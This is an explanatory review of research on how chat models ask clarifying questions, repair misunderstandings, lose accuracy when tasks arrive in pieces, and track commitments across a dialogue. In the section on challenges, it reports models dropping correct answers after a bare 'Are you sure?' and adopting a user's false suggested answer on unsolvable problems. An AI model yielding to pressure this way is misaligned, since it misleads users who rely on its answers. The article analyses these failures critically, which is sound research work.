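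Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn addressed a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% when the preceding user turn had also done so. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, for example because the wrong reply stays in the history. But some requests may be difficult from the start, which would produce the same pattern without one misunderstanding causing the next. Logs alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

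The researchers then tested whether the user's message alone predicts trouble. They tagged each message in the WildChat data by what the user did in the next turn, such as moving the task forward or repairing a misunderstanding, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the tag without the chat model's reply. It scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the message only weakly predicts trouble. GPT-4o-mini, given only a few examples, scored 0.51.

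The RIFTS benchmark contains 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. A forecaster's prediction for each message determines whether the correct response is a follow-up question, a clarifying question or neither. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and on about 2% of the rest. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when a forecaster's predictions determined whether it was instructed to ask a question.

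These scores depend on debatable judgments about which messages need clarification. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as one, though a short list of common causes would be a reasonable reply. The 54% may also overstate how well the fix works. The forecaster that steered the model and the one that selected the test messages were trained on separate data, but they learned the same task from the same source, so the score partly measures how well the two forecasters agree.

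### More recent models

Tests published in 2026 found different rates of clarifying questions, partly because they set up the choice between asking and answering differently. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, mostly from the GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generations, on 1,000 short factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. None of the models asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions, but the researchers had told them to answer directly, which would discourage asking. When the researchers instead asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. However, many also called clear questions ambiguous, so these figures may overstate how well they recognised ambiguity.

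Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed important details from exam-style questions and had a simulated user supply whatever the model asked for. Within three rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 obtained every missing detail before answering in only about 12% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered correctly in 57% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 50%, so not every missing detail was essential.

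Other models ask readily when the ambiguity is plain. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models only on requests whose wording reveals the ambiguity and allowed up to five questions. Most models asked between one and two on average. A dialogue earns 1 point if the model settles on the meaning the user intended, and loses points for every token the model writes and for unhelpful questions. The paper compares the models' scores with those of a planner that knows the possible meanings in advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain over answering immediately was about 44% of the planner's, and GPT-5.4 Nano's was about 11%. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, found the right meaning 74% of the time but asked about four questions per dialogue and wrote so much that its average score was −4.2.

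Better reasoning does not always lead to better questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that thinking modes improved code when the requirements were complete but did little for the quality of clarification when they were ambiguous. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) also cites evidence that models' clarification requests often don't match human patterns. More encouragingly, Anthropic's usage data show that its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Asking is easier to justify on a long coding task than in a quick chat because a wrong guess can waste hours of work.

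### What a question is worth

Suppose five users paste the same paragraph into a chat and write, "Translate this into Portuguese." Three want Brazilian Portuguese and two want European Portuguese, but nothing in their messages shows which. The model can translate into Brazilian Portuguese straight away, or it can ask which variety the user wants. Score a correct translation 1 and an incorrect one 0, and let c be the cost of an extra round to the user. If asking leads to the right translation 90% of the time, the average values are

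direct answer: 3/5 = 0.6

question: 0.9 − c

Asking is better when c is below 0.3. If four of the five users wanted Brazilian Portuguese, the direct answer would be worth 0.8, and asking would be better only when c was below 0.1.

With single-turn labels, each user chooses between the two replies. The three who want Brazilian Portuguese already have what they need, so they choose the translation. The other two choose the question. A majority vote therefore favours the translation by three to two, whatever the value of c. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the five separate labels would also favour the translation, with a reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

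These five raters know what they meant and correctly predict how the conversation would go after the question. Their labels still favour the wrong reply if c is small, because a label records which reply someone prefers but not by how much. With c at 0.1, each of the three loses 0.2 if the model asks, while each of the other two gains 0.8. Outside raters may not notice that the request has two readings, in which case all five labels may favour the translation.

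### Labels that wait for the user's answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that single-turn labels were the reason models rarely ask. They proposed double-turn preferences, which judge a question by the answer it leads to in the next round. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Take a factual question to which human annotators gave several different answers, and treat each answer as the one that a particular user wants.
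2. Have the model write several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have a second model play each user in turn and reply to each clarifying question.
4. Have the first model give a final answer based on each reply.
5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. Score the direct answer by the share of users it suits.
6. Turn the scores into preference pairs for DPO, with ties going to the direct answer.

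In the translation example, the direct answer would score 0.6 and the question about 0.9, so the question would be labelled the better response. Ties go to the direct answer, so the model isn't rewarded for questions that make no difference. However, the rule doesn't subtract c, the penalty for the extra round. If c were 0.35, asking would be worth only 0.55 to the users, less than the direct answer's 0.6, but it would still be labelled the better response.

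Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on models that always ask a question. They ranked the same sets of candidate questions in two ways, one using Starling, a reward model fitted to 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and the other using the users' final answers (double-turn labels). They then measured F1, which reflects how well the models' final answers match the answers the users wanted. Double-turn labels raised F1 from 28.3 to 32.8 for Llama 2, from 29.5 to 33.9 for Gemma and from 30.9 to 36.5 for Llama 3.

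This comes closer to testing the single-turn label than the before-and-after comparisons do, because the training method and the candidates stayed the same. But the two rankings differed in more than their use of later turns, since Starling had learned to judge replies in general, while the double-turn labels drew on known correct answers to these questions. Using later turns also did not always help. A third ranking used them but scored candidates by the probability the model gave to the right answer. With Llama 2, this produced an F1 of 27.2, lower than with Starling, though it beat Starling with the other two models.

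Some of the improvement may have come from the simulated users. F1 rose even on unambiguous questions, which have only one interpretation, from 31.0 to 38.3 for Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clarifying questions help models find correct answers more generally. But the simulated user had access to the intended answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, other replies could still have hinted at it.

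Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. Across their experiments, these models judged when to answer directly 3% more accurately than existing methods. With Llama 2, the accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 60.1% and 57.7% for two alternatives and 55.4% for random choices with the same share of direct answers. A separate model trained only to decide whether to ask matched human labels of ambiguity better than theirs did, at 59.0% against 53.7%. Zhang and colleagues argue that their model asks when it can use the reply, rather than whenever the question is ambiguous.

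Deciding when to ask proved harder than improving the questions. The Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask did so in 56% of cases and had an F1 of 24.3, well below the 32.8 of the model that always asked. The experiments allowed only one question per conversation, whereas later methods such as CollabLLM simulate longer continuations.

### The cost of asking

Users may dislike needless questions, and training a model to ask for missing details seems to make it ask more of them. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on requests with details removed. The reward was +0.8 or +1 for asking about missing details, −0.8 for asking about anything else and −2 for answering too early. Accuracy on incomplete questions rose from 33% to 62%. The share of cases in which the model asked a question despite already having every detail also rose, from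 0.3% to 3%.

On another benchmark, the share of clear tasks that the model handled without asking a question fell from 100% to 62.5%. The published percentages fit a test with only eight clear tasks, so the model may have asked unnecessary questions on just three. One would still expect a drop, because the reward penalises an early answer more than a useless question and nearly all the training requests had something missing.

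People seem to like relevant questions. In a user study of a coding assistant, *Curiosity by Design* (2025) found that participants preferred the answers from a version that asks clarifying questions. They favoured its answers for precision and focus in 82% of cases, and for correctness in 66%. They did not rate the effort of getting those answers.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before making a recommendation. Each question offered two options, which made it easy to answer, much like the restricted offers people use in conversational repair. Those who answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9), and only 17% of them found answering effortful. The researchers had selected the questions for relevance,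 so the study doesn't show how people react to irrelevant ones.

The questions also made people less careful. Participants who had answered them spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. The researchers had planted errors that violated the participant's instructions in two-thirds of the recommendations. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They were especially likely to accept one when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about.

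Double-turn labels from human raters could be biased toward clarifying questions. A rater who has just answered a relevant question may feel understood, check the final answer less carefully and prefer the question even when the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing each final answer with a known correct one, but many requests to chat models have no such answer.

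## Repair after a misunderstanding or a wrong answer

When a model answers an unclear request without asking what the user meant, the user may have to correct a misunderstanding. Suppose a user asks for a muffin recipe "for twelve", meaning twelve muffins. The model writes a recipe for twelve people with two muffins each, and in its next turn it adds a shopping list and a cost estimate. The user then writes, "No, twelve muffins."

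To repair this, the model has to identify "twelve" as the trouble source, reread the first request with the other meaning, and halve the recipe. It also has to discard everything based on the mistake, including the shopping list and the cost, even though the user mentioned neither. The old recipe stays in the history that the model reads before every later reply, so it can still cause errors after the correction.

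Early studies of third-position repair found that models struggled with several of these steps. As Lachenmaier and colleagues report, Balaraman and colleagues (2023) showed that GPT models often failed to take a user's correction into account in later turns. Pütz and Esposito (2024) argued that models, unlike people, don't try another interpretation of what the user said earlier.

### Right and wrong answers under challenge

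When a user questions the answer to a sum, the model first has to work out whether anything needs repair. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested this with 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. They counted a reply to an unsolvable problem as correct only if the model said that the problem had no answer. One unsolvable problem was to find how many crayons Faye has if she puts −6 crayons in each of 16 rows. Claude multiplied the two numbers and answered −96.

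They gave every problem to five models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Phi-4, Mistral 7B, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. This produced 25,555 first replies. They then challenged each reply in three separate ways, which produced another 76,665:

1. "Are you sure?"
2. "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
3. "Shouldn't it be 36?"

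The first challenge only hints at trouble, the second points to the trouble source, and the third offers a replacement. The researchers picked 36 because it wasn't the right answer to any of the solvable problems.

Before any challenge, the models solved 85–98% of the solvable problems but recognised only 18–45% of the unsolvable ones. According to an automatic classifier, 42% (Phi-4) to 70% (Claude) of the wrong replies to unsolvable problems mentioned what was wrong with the question but still gave a number. The classifier was only 75% accurate, so these shares are rough.

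On the solvable problems, the models reacted to the challenges in very different ways. The ranges below cover the three forms of challenge.

| Model | First answers correct | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98% | 12–24% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63–92% | at most 62% |
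| DeepSeek's distilled model | 95% | 57–69% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely gave up a correct answer, but they also repeated 72–82% of their wrong ones. DeepSeek's model corrected most of its wrong answers but also abandoned 31–43% of its correct ones, although the user had given no reason for doubt. A bare "Are you sure?" harmed its answers more than the false suggestion of 36 did. For the strongest models, the last column is based on few cases because they made few mistakes. Claude's percentages are consistent with a set of only 51 problems.

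A single score for how often a model changes its answer would hide both faults. A low score could mean that the model is steady or that it is stubborn, and which of these matters more depends on how many first answers were right. Let a be the share of first answers that were right, k the share of right answers that the model keeps, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Then

accuracy after the challenge = a · k + (1 − a) · c

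For DeepSeek's model on solvable problems, averaging over the three challenges, this is roughly 0.95 · 0.62 + 0.05 · 0.66, or 62%, so the challenges cost it about 33 points. On unsolvable problems it is 0.18 · 0.77 + 0.82 · 0.49, or 54%, a gain of 36 points. The same readiness to reconsider ruined one set of results and rescued the other. (The paper also reports 54% for the unsolvable problems. For the solvable ones an appendix gives 37%, which doesn't fit the paper's own figures for kept and corrected answers.)

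Subtracting one rate from the other doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-4o changed about 28% of its wrong answers and under 1% of its right ones, a difference of about 27 points. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was usually wrong too. DeepSeek's model changed at least 66% of its wrong answers and 38% of its right ones, a difference of about 28 points. The models have opposite faults but nearly the same score, so a test of repair needs to report k and c separately.

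The suggestion of 36 had the most effect on unsolvable problems, where the models had no correct answer to keep. Claude kept 98% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times across the 2,600 unsolvable ones. GPT-4o did not tend to adopt the suggestion. Each challenge was made only once, so results may differ when users persist for several rounds.

Lachenmaier and colleagues suspect that RLHF makes models answer unsolvable problems by rewarding helpfulness and compliance over holding back, but they didn't test this. Any explanation based on preference training would also have to account for models that fail in opposite directions when challenged.

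### Tasks revealed piece by piece

Instead of pointing out a mistake, users often just add a detail, and the model has to notice that it conflicts with its earlier guess. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting the instructions of existing benchmark tasks into pieces called shards. One maths problem, for example, asks how much profit Josh makes on a house he buys for $80,000 and repairs for $50,000, if the repairs raise its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on his home, then gives the price, the cost of the repairs and the rise in value in separate messages.

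A language model split and reworded the instructions. The researchers then put all the pieces of each instruction into one message and discarded the instruction if models scored below 80% of their score on the original. They checked and edited the rest by hand. This left 90–120 instructions for each of six tasks: writing code, database queries, calls to software tools, answers to maths problems, table captions and summaries.

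In each test conversation, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and chose which piece to reveal next, at most one per message, so it could respond to a clarifying question with the relevant piece. The tested model wasn't told that more details would follow. The system scored each answer the model gave, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out. The best answer counted, so a model had several attempts in these conversations but only one when it received the whole instruction at once.

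Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were tested in more than 200,000 conversations. Their scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when they received the task in pieces over several messages than when they received the original instruction. When all the pieces came in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording the instruction into pieces explains little of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

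Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format, which let Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. If S is the set of scores from the ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100, then

aptitude A = the 90th percentile of S

unreliability U = the 90th percentile of S − the 10th percentile of S

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst. Aptitude fell by about 15% when the task arrived in pieces, while unreliability rose by 112%. Models could usually still do the tasks, but their success varied far more from run to run.

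This division depends heavily on the definitions. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so each run scores 0 or 100. A model that solves an instruction in all ten runs has A = 100 and U = 0. If it succeeds in only six runs, A stays at 100 but U rises to 100. A large drop in the success rate can therefore appear entirely as unreliability. The measures show that the model still has the ability, but not that randomness causes the failures.

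Reducing randomness helped only a little when instructions were given in pieces. The first version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tests temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on original instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 on instructions given in pieces. Small differences in an early reply may still send the conversation in a different direction.

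The 2025 version also gives results for two ways of repeating what the user has said, on the code, database, tool and maths tasks.

| How the task arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One new piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One new piece per message, then a last message restating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

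The bottom row comes closest to a repair. The last message says the model's earlier answers were wrong, lists every piece and asks for another try. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when given the same list in a fresh conversation. Since the last message contained everything needed for the task, the earlier conversation must have caused the difference, as one would expect if models have trouble dropping what depended on an error.

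### Models released since

More recent models still lose performance when instructions come in pieces, though estimates of how much vary widely. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the same six kinds of task and scored only the final answer. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-4o lost 19.3, so the newer models did better under the same conditions. But GPT-4o lost about 28 points on average in Laban and colleagues' results, so part of the apparent progress since then comes from the change of set-up.

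In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split up questions that require several facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 17% lower on average when the clues came one at a time. Some of that drop came from rewording the questions. When the models could search a collection of documents, the drop was 11.7% if they searched with all the user's messages so far and 16.3% if they used only the latest message. Unreliability rose by 47%, less than half the increase that Laban and colleagues found.

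*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest loss for a recent model. GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1% over four tasks when given full instructions, but 48.5% when given the instructions in pieces. (The paper prints 92.7% for the first figure, but its four task scores average 91.1%.) GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, scored 53.6% on the same tasks with the instructions in pieces.

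### Answering too early

One explanation is that models answer before they have enough information. On the code and maths tasks, Laban and colleagues grouped conversations by when the model first offered an answer. The average score was 30.9 when it answered in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. They couldn't make this comparison on the other four tasks because models mostly answered in the first round. Answers also grew longer as conversations went on, and final attempts were 20–300% longer than answers to complete instructions, so models seem to add to their first attempt when they should start again.

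The comparison of early and late answers doesn't hold the task fixed, and models may wait longer on tasks that they handle well anyway. A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained models to wait, using a method called RLAAR. It works as follows:

1. Split maths and coding problems into pieces and reveal them one per round, with the model writing its own replies throughout.
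2. In about 90% of these conversations, reveal every piece and give a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct.
3. In the other 10%, stop before all the pieces are out and give a reward of 1 if the model's last reply abstains.
4. Begin with complete problems, then two pieces, and add another once the average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete problems.

The main measure is the ratio of accuracy on tasks given in pieces over several messages to accuracy on the same pieces given in one message. Training raised this ratio from 62.6% to 75.1% for Qwen3-8B, an open model. Average accuracy on tasks given in pieces rose from about 51% to 61%, while accuracy with all the pieces in one message stayed near 81%, so the model learned to handle the conversation better without becoming much better at the tasks. It also improved on database and tool tasks, which were not in the training data.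 Training it to imitate replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, left the ratio almost unchanged at 62.7%.

An experiment with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B separates the two rewards.

| Training | Accuracy ratio | Abstained when pieces were missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% of conversations reward abstaining | 71.9% | 68.4% |
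| 50% of conversations reward abstaining | 27.4% | 92.8% |

More than half of the improvement appeared only when the model could earn a reward for waiting, which supports the idea that early answers cause part of the loss. With too much of this reward, the model abstained even when it had all the information it needed to answer. Abstaining is also a limited form of repair, because the user learns that something is missing but not what it is.

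RLAAR shows that further training can weaken the habit of answering early, but it doesn't show how models acquired the habit. Liu and colleagues attribute it to helpfulness training, which often penalizes evasive replies. Single-turn labels could have this effect, for the same reason they can discourage clarifying questions. But the second row of the table shows another possible source. Rewarding correct answers at the end of whole conversations, without any preference labels, made the model less likely to abstain than before.

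### Misreading what the user wants

Liu and colleagues consider an early guess reasonable and place the failure in what follows. They describe a reply as the result of two steps, working out the user's intent and then carrying it out:

P(reply | history) = sum over possible intents of P(reply | intent) · P(intent | history)

By their account, models are good at the second step but fail at the first. When a user adds a fragment without objecting to the model's last answer, the model treats this as acceptance and builds on a wrong guess. This would often be correct in ordinary conversation, where people who see that they have been misunderstood usually say so, but the simulated users in these tests rarely do.

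Their remedy is a mediator, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which is all the assistant sees. To guide the mediator, another model compares failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, five for each type of task, and derives a short list of rules. The mediator raised the average from 53.6% to 73.9% for GPT-4o-mini, from 48.5% to 72.6% for GPT-5.2, and from 60.8% to 81.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

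Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation, which reached 56.5%, and with a plain summary, which reached 54.7%. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, at least in conversations this short.

The mediator's success is weaker evidence for mismatched intent. One of its published rules is to use only what the user said and ignore the AI's responses. The rewriting therefore both clarifies the request and removes the model's wrong answers, and the experiment can't show which helped.

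The claim that better training alone cannot close the gap is harder to accept. Liu and colleagues argue that what the user leaves out is missing from the conversation, but in this benchmark the user has supplied every piece by the end. When Laban and colleagues put the pieces into one message, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4%, about ten points more than the mediator achieved, although the two studies ran separately and ordered the pieces differently. RLAAR also reduced the loss by training the model without any information about individual users.

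### The model's own replies

Removing a model's earlier answers, which might mislead it, improved its final answer only slightly in a test by Li, Li and colleagues. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write the last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss when the model receives the task in pieces.

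The small average combines large gains and large losses. Removing the models' earlier replies raised scores on tool tasks by 22.3 points. It lowered scores on code by 13.3, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful even when it contains mistakes. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower without its earlier replies, while the other four models improved. On the pass-or-fail tasks, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

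Replacing the replies also shortens the history. To check whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the neutral word until each replacement was as long as the original. In a sample of 264 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by 6.9 points and the long ones by 6.8, so the benefit didn't come from the shorter history.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Of the individual replacements, 32% improved the result, 58% made no difference and 11% made it worse. Replies near the end of the conversation mattered no more than earlier ones.

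Some of this is chance, because a model that failed once may succeed on a second try. For 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations, the researchers compared each edited version with a rerun that left the reply in place, and editing still gave an average advantage of 8.5 points. So a wrong reply can cause a later failure, but deleting all of the model's replies also discards useful work.

Condensing the history is a less drastic approach. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to rewrite the conversation after every four rounds, following worked examples of what to keep word for word and what to drop. A simple rule skips the rewrite when the history contains long user messages and the model's replies repeatedly refer to the same details. In ten-round conversations, the method cut the history by up to 72%.

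The guided rewriting had a small effect on accuracy. With Llama 3.3 70B as the chat model, scores rose by 1.4 to 5.7 points on the four pass-or-fail tasks but fell on three other tests, including one of memory for earlier instructions. Across all ten datasets, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). The database score rose by 2.5 points although the average history shrank only from 105 tokens to 104, so gains of this size may be noise. GPT-5 improved by 3.3%, and all 13 models tested did somewhat better in conversations of six or more rounds. Plain summaries did worse than the guided rewriting because they often left out important instructions.

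MT-OSC therefore reduces computation more clearly than it repairs misunderstandings. If the history's length were the main cause of the loss, cutting it so heavily should have helped more. Irrelevant messages do have some effect, since adding one or two on a related topic lowered scores by about 8%.

### How artificial the tests are

Real users seldom reveal exactly one requirement per message, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a test built this way could seem adversarial. They therefore divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Splitting the instructions in two was enough to raise GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49, and further division made much less difference. However, all 31 instructions were complex enough to divide into eight pieces, so splitting simpler requests in two might not have the same effect. The order of the pieces doesn't seem to explain the loss, because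 Liu and colleagues arranged them in a logical sequence and still found large drops in performance.

Laban and colleagues expect models to do even worse with real users, who misunderstand terms, get frustrated and sometimes leave out details. But real users in the WildChat and Bing logs also object, whereas the simulated user rarely told the model it had gone wrong. An objection might stop an early mistake from carrying over into later turns, or it might make a model like DeepSeek's distilled one abandon a correct answer.

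Scores also fall in later rounds when the questions come from real people, not just when researchers split an instruction into parts. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' own medical questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 in the first round to 59.0 in the second. GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, and Claude Haiku's had fallen 25 points by the third round. Some of the decline may occur because patients' follow-ups are harder to answer than their opening questions.

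## Commitments and consistency across a dialogue

A speaker who retracts a mistaken answer also has to retract whatever depended on it. Philosophers who study argument have worked out rules for this, based on a running record of what each party has said or accepted.

### Commitment stores and conversational score

The philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced the commitment store in his book *Fallacies* (1970). He studied arguments as moves in a dialectical system, which he described as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues" (quoted in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'*, 2010). Each participant has a store, a public list of the statements they have made or accepted, whether or not they believe them. Making a statement adds it to the speaker's store, and declaring "no commitment" to it removes it. If a store contains both a statement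 and its negation, the other party can demand a resolution, and the owner must then withdraw one of them.

*Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) compares conversation to baseball. The score of a baseball game determines which plays are correct, and each play changes the score. A conversation's score includes what the parties take for granted and which cat they mean by "the cat". This score affects what they can acceptably say next, and each remark changes it.

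Conversation differs from baseball in what happens after an incorrect move. A batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of four has broken the rules. In a conversation, the score tends to change so that the remark becomes acceptable, which Lewis calls accommodation. For example, "All Fred's children are asleep" requires Fred to have children. If nobody objects, the parties now take it for granted that he does.

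*Scorekeeping* (2018) combines the two ideas: a speaker who asserts something proposes to add it to the common ground and also undertakes a commitment.

### A store at work

Suppose a user who is moving house writes, "I have 8 cubic metres of furniture, and my licence only covers vans up to 3.5 tonnes. How many trips will I need?" The model answers, "One. The medium van holds 10 cubic metres." The user replies that the hire company lists the van at 6 cubic metres. The model writes, "Then I had the wrong figure, and you'll need two trips."

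| Turn | Change to the user's store | Change to the model's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (user) | Adds the 8 cubic metres of furniture and the licence limit | None |
| 2 (model) | None | Accepts both of the user's statements; adds "the van holds 10" and "one trip is enough" |
| 3 (user) | Adds "the hire company lists 6" | None |
| 4 (model) | None | Removes "the van holds 10" and "one trip is enough"; adds "the van holds 6" and "two trips" |

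Now suppose the model's second reply is only "Book the van for the whole day, because you'll need two trips." This adds "two trips" to the model's store without removing anything. The user can't tell whether the model accepted the hire company's figure, changed its estimate of the load or failed to use its first answer. If the user later asks whether a sofa will fit too, the model might work from either figure.

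### Rules for taking something back

*The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) explains the rules for retraction that Krabbe and Douglas Walton proposed in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). If people could withdraw anything at any time, nobody could build an argument on what the other side had granted. But someone who never withdraws anything, even when faced with a convincing argument, isn't a reasonable discussant.

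The rules therefore depend on the kind of commitment. A speaker must defend an assertion if challenged, whereas a mere concession is a statement the speaker lets the other side use without promising to defend it. Speakers can withdraw assertions and, in relaxed discussions, many concessions too. If the concession is a presumption, such as the general reliability of an almanac, the other party can ask for a reason. Some concessions are fixed for the whole dialogue, and anyone who rejects one has in effect left the dialogue. The licence limit is much like these fixed concessions, since the model can't drop it and still answer the user's question.

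A speaker who withdraws one reason also withdraws the other reasons that worked together with it and anything they offered in its support. When the model gives up the figure of 10 cubic metres, it loses its argument for one trip. The conclusion stays in its store because there might be another argument for it, such as one based on hiring a larger van. The model has to find such an argument or withdraw the conclusion. The rules also prevent a speaker from accepting every premise of an argument while rejecting its conclusion. If the model had insisted that one trip in the medium van was enough, it would have had to reject either the user's figure of 8 cubic metres or the hire company's figure of 6.

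Under these rules, a speaker can withdraw an assertion without explaining why, because doing so concedes a point to the opponent. That makes sense in a dispute, where each side is trying to win. A chat model loses nothing by giving in, and its user is usually relying on the answer, not trying to defeat it. Chat models therefore need a stricter standard. A change of position is sound only if the model acknowledges it and is responding to a reason, not just to pressure.

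A model's reason for changing its answer can be new evidence, an argument, or an error it finds by checking its own work. "Are you sure?" gives no reason by itself, but it can prompt a check that finds an error. A change needs a reason even when the new answer is correct. A model that gives in to pressure may happen to reach the right answer, but the user has no better grounds for trusting the new answer than the first.

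### Four kinds of consistency

"Consistency" can refer to at least four different things.

| What the model has to do | How it could fail in the example |
|---|---|
| Avoid contradicting itself | It says one trip, then two, and withdraws nothing |
| Keep the user's earlier constraints | Twenty rounds later, it recommends a 7.5-tonne lorry |
| Keep its promises | It writes "I'll remind you on Friday" and sends no reminder |
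| Keep an accurate record of who said what | It writes "As you said, the van holds 10 cubic metres" |

A model can avoid contradicting itself and still fail to take account of what the user says. For example, it might repeat "10 cubic metres" however often the user cites the hire company. Promises also differ in kind from statements, and Walton and Krabbe treat commitments to act separately.

A rater who reads the whole history can use a single-turn label to penalise a contradiction, but first has to check whether the model withdrew its earlier statement. Marking down every reply that conflicts with an earlier one would also penalise sound corrections, and could teach a model to defend its mistakes.

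Commitments that pay off later are harder to reward. Suppose two first replies both say "one trip", and one adds, "I'll only suggest vans that your licence covers." Say that reading the extra sentence costs the user 0.01, that there is a 20% chance of a later question about a different van, and that the sentence raises the model's chance of a suitable answer to that question from 70% to 90%. With a suitable answer worth 1, the sentence is worth on average

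0.2 · (0.9 − 0.7) − 0.01 = 0.03

When the rater compares the two replies, only the sentence's drawback is visible. If the question comes up later, a label on the later reply counts toward that reply, not toward the earlier sentence that helped produce it.

### Early tests of scorekeeping

Researchers found that dialogue models tracked speakers' commitments poorly even before preference-trained chat models became common. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) tested DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, on 4,041 pairs of contradictory sentences, such as "i am a nurse" and "i am a kindergarten teacher". They presented each pair once as one speaker's words and once with a marker indicating a change of speaker. A model that tracks commitments should assign the second sentence a lower probability when the same speaker says both. DialoGPT did so for 59%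 of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Even this small effect is uncertain. Some of the pairs didn't conflict, since a person with nursing skills can teach kindergarten. The test also lacked a comparison with compatible sentences, so the speaker marker alone might have shifted the probabilities.

*Can Visual Dialogue Models Do Scorekeeping?* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2022) tests whether models that ask and answer questions about a picture keep track of which statements are true and which are shared. Only the answerer sees the picture, so each answer turns a private fact into a shared one. The paper trains a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal state, whether a statement is true and whether both parties already share it. After five rounds, the classifier was right about 62% of the time for the answerer, compared with 35–38% when random numbers or zeros replaced the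 internal state during training. On a separate sample of 94 items, people scored 92% and the models 50–52%. Only 38% of statements switched from private to shared once, at the right moment, and never switched back.

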